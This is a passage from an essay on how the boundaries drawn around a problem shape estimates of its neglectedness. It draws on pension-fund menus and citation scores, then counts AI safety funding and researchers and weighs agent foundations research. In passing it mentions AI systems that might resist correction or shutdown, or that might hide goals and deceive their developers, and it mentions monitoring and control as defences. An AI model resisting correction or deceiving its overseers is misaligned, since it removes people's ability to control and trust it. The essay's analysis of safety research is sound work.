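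The original designs had weaknesses. Li and Feldman planned to replicate three of the studies, and *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2022) includes comments on their plan from a reviewer, Leonardo Cohen. He thought most people would not understand that the second step of the charity task divided only the local share. He also objected that the original researchers had used a statistical test unsuited to percentages, which might explain their surprisingly large effect. In a third study, about choosing wines, the researchers had discarded participants whose choices did not fit the analysis and measured expertise by the number of bottles people consumed.

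The wine result therefore gives only modest support to the claim that experience weakens the effect. Fox, Ratner and Lieb also found a weaker effect among people with stronger preferences. This may help explain a failed replication with candy, since most people know which candy they like, but few have a settled view on how much aid a family with a given income should get. In that replication, 300 participants in three experiments chose from varieties spread over several bowls. The grouping had no clear influence on children and none on adults, even when the method closely matched one of the original studies.

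Managers may have the same tendency. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition dependence in decision analysis, resource allocation, and consumer choice*, review evidence of it in how organisations divide money among risky projects, divisions and stakeholders. They argue that people first mentally sort the options into groups and then lean towards equal shares for each group. If so, rewriting a list of causes will not help much when a donor already thinks of them as, say, "health", "animals" and "the future". This may also explain why participants in Elga and colleagues' study of existential risks spread their money too evenly. They saw three risks, and grouping the same dangers differently might have changed their allocations.

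### The dispute over pension menus

In an American 401(k) plan, employees divide their own retirement savings among funds that their employer has picked. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some employees use a "1/n strategy", dividing their contributions evenly across the available funds. Someone who does this with one stock fund and one bond fund holds 50% in stocks, and adding a second, almost identical stock fund raises that share to 67%. They also found that the proportion invested in stocks depended strongly on the proportion of stock funds in the plan.

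Huberman and Jiang (2006) reached a different conclusion in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, which used the 2001 records of 572,157 employees in 638 plans. People tended to split their money evenly, but only among the few funds they had picked. The typical participant used three funds, whether the plan offered a handful or dozens, and less than 0.5% held every fund available. Of the new participants who chose two funds, 64% divided their contributions almost equally.

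The proportion of stock funds on the menu made little difference to how much employees put into stocks. When Huberman and Jiang controlled for income, age and other characteristics, each extra percentage point of stock funds was associated with about 0.18 points more in stocks, compared with a full point under a strict 1/n strategy. Almost all participants had menus with between 50% and 80% stock funds, and going from 50% to 80% would raise an employee's stock allocation by only 5.4 points. The median participant put 80% into stocks.

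The effect was 0.29 in plans with ten funds or fewer and 0.06 in larger plans, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the effect in small plans may not be psychological. An employee who wants an international stock fund can't buy one if the plan doesn't offer it, so adding the fund would raise that employee's stock holdings for a good reason.

Thaler and Benartzi had relied mainly on experiments and whole-plan figures, and Huberman and Jiang argued that whole-plan figures exaggerate the influence of the menu. In random pairs of employees from plans with different menus, the employee offered more stock funds had the higher stock allocation 50% of the time, the same as chance. In random pairs of plans, the plan with more stock funds had the higher allocation 58% of the time.

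Huberman and Jiang simulated how this could happen by assuming that 1% of employees follow the menu exactly and everyone else ignores it. When two plans with 100 members each were compared, the plan with more stock funds had the higher stock allocation 52.7% of the time. With 2,000 members each, it did so 66.4% of the time, because the unrelated choices of the other 99% averaged out. These percentages are a poor guide to how much money moves, however. If 1% of employees follow the menu, raising the share of stock funds on the menu by ten percentage points raises the plan's average stock allocation by only a tenth of a point.

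Employers might also offer more stock funds because their employees like stocks. Brown, Liang and Weisbenner (2007), in *Individual Account Investment Options and Portfolio Choice*, followed the same plans over time to control for lasting differences between workforces. They estimated that raising the share of stock funds on the menu from a third to a half increases the allocation to stock funds by 7.5 percentage points. That is about 0.45 points for each percentage point added to the menu share, well above Huberman and Jiang's 0.18. A change in a workforce's tastes could still lead the employer to offer more stock funds and the employees to invest more in them, so the true effect may be smaller.

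The number of options may explain part of the gap. Brown and colleagues illustrate their figure with a plan that grows from three options to four, and Huberman and Jiang found the strongest effects in small plans. So the grouping probably matters more to a donor choosing among four broad causes than to one choosing among fifty charities, especially if the donor already has a few favourites. Neither team tested donors, whose preferences between causes might be stronger or weaker than employees' preferences between funds.

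### Citation scores and the boundaries of a field

Citation scores depend on how a field's boundary is drawn, not on anyone's psychology. Researchers in some fields cite one another far more than those in others, so raw citation counts are a poor way to compare a mathematician with a cell biologist. Bibliometricians, who study scientific publishing statistically, therefore divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, age and type, which makes a score of 1 the world average. In a 2008 report, a Dutch medical centre classed a score of 0.80 as below average, but warned that a low score did not by itself show underperformance.

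Suppose a rabies paper has 12 citations, and papers of the same age average 6 in rabies and 15 in infectious disease. Dividing its citations by the field average gives a score of 2 if its field is rabies and 0.8 if it is infectious disease. The choice of field therefore determines whether the paper is rated more or less influential than average.

Bibliometricians have measured how the choice of comparison group affects citation rankings. They counted four years of citations to the 1998 articles in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journals, and ranked each article at five levels: within its journal, its speciality, its sub-discipline, its broad discipline and science as a whole. An article's rank changed substantially from one level to another, and the list of top-cited articles depended completely on the level. Rankings within journals differed greatly from those at all the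 other levels, probably because journals select papers partly by quality, so a good paper in a leading journal is compared only with other good papers.

The researchers thought each level offered a legitimate perspective, and they did not treat the instability as a fault in the measure. In the rabies example, a funder choosing between two rabies laboratories would want to compare papers with other rabies papers. That comparison is useless for choosing between rabies research and malaria research, because the average score of each field is 1 by definition, however good or bad its work is. A narrow boundary removes differences in citation habits from the scores, but it also removes any real difference in quality between the fields.

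This method needs changes before it can be applied to neglectedness. The paper has 12 citations whichever field it belongs to, but when a problem is defined more narrowly, its scale has to shrink along with its budget. The denominators also differ, because splitting a field into two similar halves leaves the average number of citations per paper the same but gives each half only half the budget.

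Papers that belong to more than one field are hard to count for the same reason as shared research in a budget. Many databases sort articles by journal, and many journals belong to several sub-fields. *Multiplicative and fractional strategies when journals are assigned to several sub-fields* (2011) compares counting each article in full in every sub-field with dividing it between them. A bibliometrician can adopt either method as a convention and adjust the averages to match. Someone counting money has less freedom, because the right count depends on the kind of work, as it did with the diagnostic device and the nurses' hours.

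## AI safety, technical alignment and single agendas counted side by side

Evaluators who have to guess the scale of AI safety can still count the money and people going to it, but the totals depend on what they include. The whole field has more than a hundred times as many people as some of its research agendas (single lines of research with their own methods and people). Even two reasonable counts of the same category can differ by a factor of two.

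The best current source on funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of charitable funders from Manifund, a platform for public grants, last updated on 1 November 2026. The most detailed count of people dates from September 2025. It lists AI safety organisations and estimates the size of each, giving totals of about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) on technical research and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same totals appear in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a discussion on the EA Forum. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of an annual guide to the field, gives rough ranges for single agendas. The Counterfactual, a blog, gives a figure for the technical grants of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

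| Level | Size | Date | Source | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $566 million | 2025 | Manifund, added up here | Grants by the listed funders, without governments or companies' own teams |
| AI safety | $1.85 billion | 2026, expected | Manifund, added up here | The same, plus some money for other causes |
| AI safety | 1,100 FTE | September 2025 | *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* | Estimated safety staff at listed organisations and company teams |
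| AI safety | "a few thousand people" | 2026 | The Counterfactual | People working on AI risk, with no stated rule |
| Technical AI safety | $140 million | 2025 | The Counterfactual | Grants by one team at Coefficient Giving |
| Technical AI safety | 600 FTE | September 2025 | The same headcount | Its technical organisations and teams |
| Reverse engineering | 100 to 200 FTE | 2025 | Arb Research | People who take trained models apart to find out how they work |
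| Tiling agents | 1 to 10 FTE | 2025 | Arb Research | Work on AI systems that could modify themselves and keep their goals |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 FTE | 2025 | Arb Research | Work on one mathematical theory of humans and AI systems as agents |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 2025 | Arb Research | Philosophy and mathematics of agency, goals and optimisation |
| Agent foundations | 8 FTE | September 2025 | The same headcount, added up here | Three groups that the compiler labelled "agent foundations" |

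The funding and headcount in this table cover different groups of people. About 245 of the 1,100 people work for large AI companies or governments, which pay them from their own budgets. Divided among the rest, the $566 million comes to about $660,000 each, far more than most researchers earn. Grants also buy computing time, events and training courses, and some cover several years, which explains part of the gap, but some of the money probably goes to people the headcount misses. Comparisons of AI safety with another cause should therefore use money for both or people for both.

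### Money for the whole field

Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of the $566 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave $35 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave $30 million. For 2026, Manifund expects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) and $200 million from Longview. It also expects $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, and $64 million from SFF. Including smaller funders, the expected total is more than three times the 2025 figure. That increase would lower AI safety's neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about one point.

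Some of the money appears in two rows because funders give through one another. For example, in 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants. Manifund thinks such repeats do not change the overall picture. Deleting the rows for BlueDot, Manifund and a new joint fund called Lightcone Commons would reduce the 2026 total by only $64 million, less than 4%.

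A bigger problem is that several rows cover more than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and cyber attacks and work on how AI affects young people. The Foundation has not published a list of these grants, and Manifund estimated the $250 million from the Foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. These three rows make up 73% of the 2026 total.

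One analyst measured the effect for a single fund by reading the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025 and assigning each to one or two causes. Organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI accounted for $28.2 million, and including every organisation that did some AI work raised the total to $30.6 million. The analyst used the midpoint, $29.4 million, which was 86% of all the money recommended. Biosecurity got about $2.6 million, and the rest went to other causes, including fertility, forecasting and mathematics. Manifund counts the full $35 million as AI safety, which is about a fifth too much. The error could be larger for funders with broader interests than SFF.

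Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending has at least three totals. Its public database lists $324 million under a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. Manifund gets $409 million by adding $85 million from a second fund, for opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). That is more than the first total even though the organisation did not mention policy work, so the database probably omits some grants.

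The public database omits some 2026 grants that Coefficient Giving has announced: $160 million for the research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. These total at least $240 million, about as much as the database lists for the whole Navigating Transformative AI fund in 2026 so far, so the public list leaves out about half of the money.

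The forecasts also change quickly. A summer edition of the digest, also called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), forecast $350 million from Longview. The running total on Longview's website had grown by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June, and the digest doubled that to cover the full year. By November Manifund had switched to $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. This newer figure may be too low, because if the website was right, Longview had nearly reached the target by midsummer. The forecast for SFF rose from $30 million to $64 million. The changes roughly cancelled, so the overall total stayed near $1.8 billion.

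Manifund's database Trace attempts to add up the field's funding over many years, which is the better denominator for research. *Announcing Trace* put the total at $2.8 billion, and by November 2026 it had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders who don't report their grants are guesses. Trace itemises only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

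### Governments and companies

Manifund's table has no row for government spending, but the 2025 headcount includes 75 FTE at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two funders that already have rows in Manifund's table. Adding the whole fund to the table would count those two funders' shares twice, and no one has published how much each backer gave.

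The table also omits Nvidia's October 2026 promise of computing time, valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, it would be the seventh-largest row for 2026, although researchers can't pay salaries with computing time. Political money is missing too. According to The Counterfactual, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group on the safety side of the American debate over AI regulation.

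AI companies do not disclose most of what they spend on their own safety teams, and this is probably the largest gap. Arb Research estimates that these teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from the companies' staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

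Even a small percentage of a company's staff could be a lot of people relative to the headcount. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, by one commenter's figure, so 1% of its staff is 30 people. The headcount includes 25 people at OpenAI, across technical and governance work. If OpenAI's safety teams were 2% of its staff, the headcount would be missing more than half of them.

### Who counts as a technical safety researcher

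The 2025 headcount relies on an AI research tool to find organisations, and on their websites, LinkedIn and published work to estimate their size. The technical list has 70 entries, the largest being the UK institute with 50 FTE and Anthropic with 40. Apart Research appeared twice by mistake, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. Two versions of the list give totals of 604 and 620 active FTE.

Commenters questioned the compiler's figures for the companies. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed, and another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. The compiler had counted only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and granted that many other employees might sometimes work on safety. This rule gives the smallest defensible number for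 a company, and counting everyone who sometimes contributes would give a much larger one. An evaluator can't choose between the two without knowing how much of their time the occasional contributors spend on safety.

The non-technical total, by contrast, may be too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed at 25 FTE, estimated that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI, with the rest covering AI ethics and the humanities more broadly. The researcher expected other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, to be overcounted too. Applying the one-quarter share to the centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute would remove about 41 of the 489 non-technical FTE, or 8%. Counting AI ethics therefore affects this total less than counting the company teams might.

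Another commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that the headcount covers only people at AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. Many academics do relevant research without using the label, and the list omitted Chinese research institutes and American centres for "responsible AI". The compiler agreed, having already suspected in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that academic work was growing faster than new organisations.

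A commenter noticed that the compiler's new estimates for earlier years were all higher than the old ones. The 2016 estimate, for example, had risen from under 50 technical researchers to more than 100. If the compiler keeps discovering people who had been working on safety for years, the present estimate of 600 is probably also too low. The commenter put the shortfall at 50% to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But part of the upward revision came from a new method, which assumes that each organisation has always had its present size and so inflates the early years. The past revisions therefore probably overstate the shortfall.

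Including what Arb Research calls iterative alignment adds over 500 FTE "in some sense" to the count, by its estimate, with most of the industry paying. Iterative alignment means adjusting a trained model until its outputs are closer to what its developers want, and the "post-training" teams at most AI companies do it. Arb Research also estimates more than 100 FTE for safeguards, the filters and monitors that block harmful requests while a model is in use. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for both, because customers want a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them.

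Whether these people belong in the denominator depends on what the next researcher plans to work on. Someone who wants to improve how chatbots are trained on human feedback joins a field where hundreds of specialists have already tried the obvious ideas. Someone who wants to work on the mathematics of self-modifying agents would lose few opportunities to them. So an evaluator could reasonably use about 1,100 technical FTE for the first career and 600 or fewer for the second.

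Trainees are another large group. Research fellowships in AI safety may have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the total 2025 headcount. Most will have spent only part of a year on research, but a quarter of a year each would still add 500 to 625 FTE.

(Comparisons with other causes need the same care. One commenter set the 1,100 against the 16.2 million people worldwide who work in renewable energy, which made AI safety look tiny. But that figure includes everyone who builds and installs solar panels, whereas the AI safety figure consists mostly of people in research and policy. Climate researchers would be a fairer comparison.)

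#### What "technical AI safety" covers

The boundary also depends on which harms the person counting has in mind. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Its review leaves out policy, misuse, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, whereas the headcount includes AI security companies and work on misuse.

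*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes two lines of defence against an AI system with harmful goals. The first is to train the model well. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, through security measures such as monitoring the system and controlling what it can access. On this view, some computer security work is technical AI safety, and the number of people in the field could be far larger than 600.

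A narrow reading of "technical alignment", meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, gives a smaller count. Excluding AI security companies, forecasters and groups that test models for dangerous abilities would cut the headcount from 620 active FTE to about 494. The testing groups, including the UK institute, account for 100 of the FTE removed.

#### Counting papers

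Publications are easier to count than people, but the count is just as sensitive to the rule for what to include. For the 2025 review, Arb Research collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", a term some academics prefer, in its title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. The review's *Methodology* also describes a search for "alignment", which turned up biology papers about lining up genetic sequences. From about 3,300 candidate links, including blog posts, the team kept some 700 to 800.

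The 2025 review has about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. *Methodology* attributes part of the increase to a more thorough search and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. Growth of 20% would have taken 300 links to 360, so the remaining increase, a factor of about 2.2, would come from the more thorough search. The headcount's compiler found similar growth in people, 21% a year for technical FTE. Counting papers in successive reviews would therefore make AI safety seem to be becoming less neglected much faster than it is.

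### Single agendas

Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says its team specializes in almost none of the agendas. Many of the FTE ranges span a factor of ten, such as 10 to 100 for "guaranteed safe AI", which seeks mathematical proofs about AI outputs. Some entries contain mistakes. Someone from AE Studio complained that the titles of the three works listed under the company's agenda did not exist. The FTE ranges are precise enough to tell a field of 150 people from a field of five, but not to rank two fields that are both listed at 1 to 10.

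The FTE estimates for single agendas sum to more than the headcount for the whole field. Excluding iterative alignment and tests of models, 51 agendas have estimates, which sum to between 780 and 2,180 FTE, compared with about 600 in the headcount for all of technical safety. The 14 interpretability agendas alone sum to between 384 and 934 FTE. The headcount lists 122 FTE in interpretability groups, although some interpretability researchers work in organisations listed under other labels.

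This is partly because Arb Research lists some people under several agendas. John Wentworth, for instance, appears under both "natural abstractions", a theory of how minds form concepts, and "behavior alignment theory". As with the shared diagnostic device, this double counting makes agendas look more crowded. To calculate each agenda's share of the total, an evaluator would need to divide each person's time between agendas, but nobody has published such a division.

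Arb Research does not collect funding figures, so funding for a single agenda has to be worked out from individual grants, and one grant can transform the total. *Regranting in 2026* (Manifund, 2026) reports that Manifund gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received the $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is more than Coefficient Giving's technical team gave to the whole field in 2025. Not all of it will go to Timaeus's original agenda, but Arb Research's estimate of 10 to 50 FTE for that agenda is probably out of date.

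Corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that does not resist correction or shutdown, is at the other end. The Corrigibility Research Fund, run by Max Harms, had awarded about $207,000 by the end of September 2026. In its first grant round, more than 100 people applied and eight received a total of $132,000. Unless most of the proposals were poor, the number of applicants suggests that this agenda is short of money more than it is short of people, which a headcount would not show.

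### What share of the value agent foundations must carry

Agent foundations is a good test of a narrow boundary because it is small and people disagree strongly about its value. Its researchers try to work out, mathematically and philosophically, what agents, goals and optimisation are, hoping that someone could use the results to build a superhuman AI that stays safe. Arb Research names eight people working on it and lists ten outputs, but gives no FTE estimate. The 2025 headcount lists 5 FTE at Dovetail Research, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal. The field also had 10 FTE at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) until 2024.

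Agent foundations has eight of the 600 people working on technical AI safety, or 1.3%. If tractability is equal throughout, it therefore scores higher than the field as a whole when solving it would deliver more than 1.3% of the value of solving all of technical AI safety. On the narrower reading of technical alignment, with 494 FTE, the threshold is 1.6%.

Arb Research links agent foundations to three other theoretical agendas, each with 1 to 10 FTE: tiling agents, behaviour alignment theory and "high-actuation spaces", a theory of goals that does not depend on how a mind is built. Its whole theory section, excluding agent foundations, has 14 to 73 FTE. The table gives the break-even share under each boundary.

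| Who counts as agent foundations | FTE | Share of 600 | Share of 1,100, with post-training teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three labelled groups | 8 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Adding the three linked agendas | 11 to 38 | 1.8% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| All theory | 22 to 81 | 3.7% to 13.5% | 2.0% to 7.4% |

The upper figures are too high because some people are counted twice. A wider boundary also takes in more value, so the question for the bottom row is whether all theory together provides 4% to 13% of the total, which differs from the question for the top row. The last column is relevant only to someone who thinks post-training teams compete for the same opportunities as the rest of the field.

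#### Past work

All these shares count only the people working now. The headcount also gives the year each organisation started and closed, which allows a rough estimate of past effort. If each organisation had always been its present size, as the compiler assumes, agent foundations would have received about 270 of the 2,900 person-years spent on technical AI safety, or 9%, and MIRI would have supplied 240 of those 270.

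That total overstates the early years. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing such research in 2015, while the assumption implies about 50. Counting only the years since 2015 lowers the break-even share to 5%. Based on past effort, then, the break-even share is 5% to 9%, several times the 1.3% based on the present headcount.

If solving agent foundations would deliver 5% of the value of technical safety, it scores almost four times as high as the whole field when effort is measured by present headcount. When past effort is counted instead, it scores between half as high as the field and the same. The ranking therefore depends on which years are counted, even though the agenda's boundary stays the same. Past effort is the better guide if the next researcher would build on MIRI's work and face the problems it could not solve, while present headcount is better if new researchers would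 mostly pursue different questions.

#### The case for a high share

The main argument for a high share is that most current methods may stop working on systems much more capable than today's. Arb Research lists many assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that training does not produce a system with hidden goals of its own, that a model cannot deceive people well without practice, and that a model trained to behave well in familiar cases will behave well in new ones. If some of these assumptions fail for superhuman AI, hundreds of people are working on methods that will break when they matter most. Arb Research classes agent foundations as one of the agendas aimed at the worst case.

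Results about agents in general would also apply to whatever kind of AI comes next. The high-actuation spaces agenda starts from the worry that tools for looking inside today's neural networks might not work on a different kind of computer. If a good theory of agents would help several other agendas, for example by clarifying what a corrigible system would look like, its value is the sum of those benefits, as with research on ageing.

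#### The case for a low share

The first argument for a low share is that time may be short. Arb Research lists company leaders' forecasts of by when AI will do all AI research, including mid-2027, March 2028 and a range from 2028 to 2035. These leaders have reasons to sound confident, but if they are even roughly right, a theory that needs 15 years of work will arrive too late unless AI systems finish it. In that case, what people do now mainly reduces the work left for the AI systems.

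The theory also has to change what companies do. In Arb Research's account of how agent foundations would help, researchers would first understand agents, then prove what is impossible or necessary, and then design safe systems. A company that builds language models by trial and error would still have to adopt that design, and each step lowers the chance of success.

MIRI worked on the subject for longer than anyone, and the headcount lists its technical work as closed in 2024 and a new advocacy team in the same year. When an organisation that knows a field well leaves it, that is stronger evidence of difficulty than a small budget alone. It doesn't show that the work has no value, since MIRI may have left because it thought advocacy was more urgent.

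Finally, other agendas could solve the same problems. Arb Research lists the difficulties each agenda would address if it succeeded. All three listed for agent foundations are also listed for tiling agents, so success in one could lower the value of the other.

#### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Two invented sets of guesses show how far optimists and pessimists about agent foundations can disagree. Suppose technical alignment currently has a 50% chance of success, so that solving it completely would add 50 percentage points. An optimist thinks there is a 20% chance that success requires a theory nobody has yet, and a 25% chance that, given such a theory, everything else would work out, including adoption by companies. Solving agent foundations would then add 5 points (20% × 25%), or 10% of the value of solving technical alignment completely. A pessimist puts the same two chances at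 4% and 10%, so solving agent foundations would add 0.4 points, or 0.8% of that value.

| | Share of value | Score relative to technical safety, by present headcount | Score relative to technical safety, by past effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 7.5 times as high | 1.1 to 2 times as high |
| Pessimist | 0.8% | 0.6 times as high | 0.09 to 0.16 times as high |

The optimist and the pessimist agree on every headcount, but their scores differ by a factor of 12.5 because they disagree about whether current methods will fail and whether a theory would be used if it existed.

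Equal tractability is also doubtful, since MIRI's history suggests that agent foundations is harder than average. If a given percentage increase in resources solves a third as much of agent foundations as of the rest, the break-even share rises from 1.3% to 4% by present headcount, and from 5–9% to 15–27% by past effort. The optimist's 10% would still be enough by present headcount but not by past effort.

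The advantage of a small headcount also shrinks quickly as people join. Adding one researcher to agent foundations raises its headcount by 12.5% but its break-even share only from 1.3% to 1.5%. Funding 50 more instead would raise the share to about 9%, since 58 of 650 technical researchers would then work on the agenda. On the optimist's numbers, further money at that point would do almost as much good spread over the rest of the field.

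## Proposed rules for where a problem should end

The number of people working on agent foundations ranges from eight to 81, depending on where an evaluator draws the boundary. "Cause P", which consists of one poor person whom nobody helps, has a budget of zero. Anyone who scores the neglectedness of either should be able to justify the boundary they chose. Four rules might provide a reason: use one boundary throughout the calculation, compare only problems of similar breadth, group together work that uses up the same opportunities, or score whatever the decision-maker can fund.

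### One boundary throughout

The most permissive rule allows any boundary, as long as scale, tractability and the denominator all use the same one. A practical way to follow it is to start from the work that would count as investment and define the problem as whatever that work could achieve. "Preparing for the intelligence explosion" then becomes something like "understanding the issues an intelligence explosion would raise", and the evaluator reduces its scale to the value of understanding those issues.

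If the evaluator does this exactly, every boundary gives the same estimate for a particular dollar. In the invented region, rabies work buys one healthy year per $1,000. Suppose the evaluator scores that work under "infectious disease", which has a scale of 100,000 healthy years and a budget of $100 million. An extra 1% is $1 million. If all of it goes to rabies, it buys about 1,000 healthy years at the current rate, or 1% of the problem, so tractability is 1%. That is ten times the 0.1% that applies when the money is divided by existing shares, and the cost is again $1,000 per healthy year.

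But the evaluator could set tractability at 1% only by already knowing what a dollar achieves against rabies. Evaluators who don't know this usually assume a typical tractability for every problem, so the boundary affects the answer and cause P keeps its infinite score.

Agent foundations satisfies the consistency rule whether it means the three labelled groups or all theoretical work. Under the wider boundary, the share of value it must account for to beat the field's average is about three to ten times larger, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either boundary. The rule does prevent the worst errors, such as dividing the value of all AI safety by the salaries of eight people.

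### Equal breadth

A stricter rule is to compare only problems of similar size and kind, such as malaria and diabetes. An evaluator can picture what a solution to each would look like, and errors in counting the resources devoted to each tend to cancel out when the two are compared.

Equal breadth also corrects for the higher top scores that finer lists tend to have. Suppose the parts of every field have scores scattered around the same typical value, with about two thirds of them within a factor of three of it. The best part of a field divided into three would typically score 2.5 times the typical value, while the best part of a field divided into fifty would score about 12 times it. An evaluator comparing these top scores would favor the finely divided field by a factor of nearly five, although the fields are equally good. Dividing both into the same number of parts removes this advantage.

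But breadth has no agreed unit. If an evaluator matches problems by budget, they all have the same denominator, so neglectedness drops out of the comparison. If the evaluator matches them by scale, the ranking depends only on budgets and tractability. That is at least coherent, but scale is often what people disagree about most. By headcount, agent foundations is about as broad as the work on self-modifying "tiling agents", which has 1 to 10 people. By scale, an optimist who thinks agent foundations carries 10% of the value of technical safety would group it with much larger agendas, while a pessimist who puts it at 0.8% would not.

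The rule would keep cause P off a list that also contains malaria. But it would still allow P to be compared with other individual people, and P would again get an infinite score alongside a neighbour who receives aid.

Equal breadth is also least useful for the hardest decisions. A large funder may have to choose between malaria and AI safety, and no part of AI safety resembles malaria, however it is split up. It may be wise not to use the framework for that choice, but the funder still has to divide its money somehow.

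### Work that uses up the same opportunities

The two rules so far govern comparisons but don't explain why some work belongs together. Diminishing returns suggest an explanation. Spending on one piece of work should be counted when judging another's neglectedness if it lowers what the next dollar spent on the other would achieve. By this test, two laboratories that screen the same chemicals for the same effect belong together, even if their grants describe the work differently. Vaccinating dogs against rabies and spraying houses against mosquitoes do not belong together, even though both fight infectious disease.

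An evaluator can make the test quantitative by giving each pair of activities an *overlap*, which is how much a dollar spent on one lowers the return to the other, compared with a dollar spent on the other itself. An overlap of 1 means that the two are the same work for this purpose, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The denominator is then a weighted sum:

effective resources for A = A's own resources + (overlap of B with A × B's resources) + the same for every other activity

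Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return on A is its scale times its tractability, divided by this sum. The $90 million of research on a diagnostic device has an overlap of 1 with rabies if it does the same job as rabies-only work. A nurse's hour spent on malaria has an overlap of 0.

This rule gives a different result for Cause P. Suppose P is one of 1,000 people who each live on $700 a year, and a programme gives $300 each to 600 of them, chosen by lot. As before, a dollar's benefit is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. A donor who doesn't know who was chosen should assume a 60% chance that P already has $1,000. If the programme expands to reach 900 people, that chance rises to 90%, and the expected value of the donor's dollar to P falls by 11%. The expected value of a dollar to anyone else on the list falls by the same amount. In this sense, poor people whom the same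 programme could help form a single problem.

If the programme will never operate where P lives, the overlap is 0 and P is a separate problem. The score stays finite as long as the denominator includes P's own income.

For agent foundations, the rule replaces the choice between boundaries with a set of overlaps. Nobody has measured these overlaps, so the values in this table are invented.

| Work | People | Overlap with agent foundations | People who count |
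|---|---|---|---|
| The three labelled groups | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| The three linked agendas | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| The rest of technical AI safety | 577 | 0.02 | 11.5 |
| Total | 600 | | 27 |

The denominator is 27 people, more than three times the number in the labelled groups and less than a twentieth of the field. People whose work hardly bears on agent foundations account for more than a third of it because there are so many of them. The total would be 21 if their overlap were 0.01 and 44 if it were 0.05. The same arithmetic makes it harder to dismiss Alphabet's $203 billion of operating expenses as a denominator for AI safety. An overlap of one thousandth would add $203 million, about as much as some estimates of total spending on the field at the time.

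Overlaps therefore make boundaries a matter of degree, and treating them as yes or no can produce absurd results. Monitoring an AI system overlaps with ordinary computer security, which overlaps with preventing bank fraud, which has almost nothing to do with AI alignment. An evaluator who merged every pair of overlapping activities would end up with a single problem covering the whole economy.

The rule can go wrong in two other ways. First, some work raises the return to other work, as the network of clinics did for the heat-stable vaccine. The two have a negative overlap, so the rule keeps them out of each other's denominators, but a funder should consider them together. Second, some work lowers the return to other work by shrinking its scale, as preventing nuclear war does to preparation for a nuclear winter. An evaluator who reduces the scale of preparation for that reason and also adds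 the prevention budget to the denominator counts the same effect twice.

### How competition law draws the line

Competition law, or antitrust, has used a similar test for decades. American courts can block a merger that may substantially reduce competition, and since the 1960s they have judged this largely from the merging companies' share of a "relevant market". A narrow market makes that share look large, just as a narrow problem makes a cause look neglected, so both sides have a reason to argue about where the market ends. When the Coca-Cola Company tried to buy Dr Pepper, its lawyers said the market was all beverages, including tap water.

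At first, courts had little principle for defining a market. According to *Gerrymandering Redux* (Werden, 2023), the Supreme Court in the 1960s accepted whatever market the government proposed. It put burglar alarms and fire alarms in one market, although neither can replace the other, and left out alarms without central monitoring, which competed with monitored ones. In a case about cans and bottles, a dissenting judge called the market "unrelated to any reality whatsoever."

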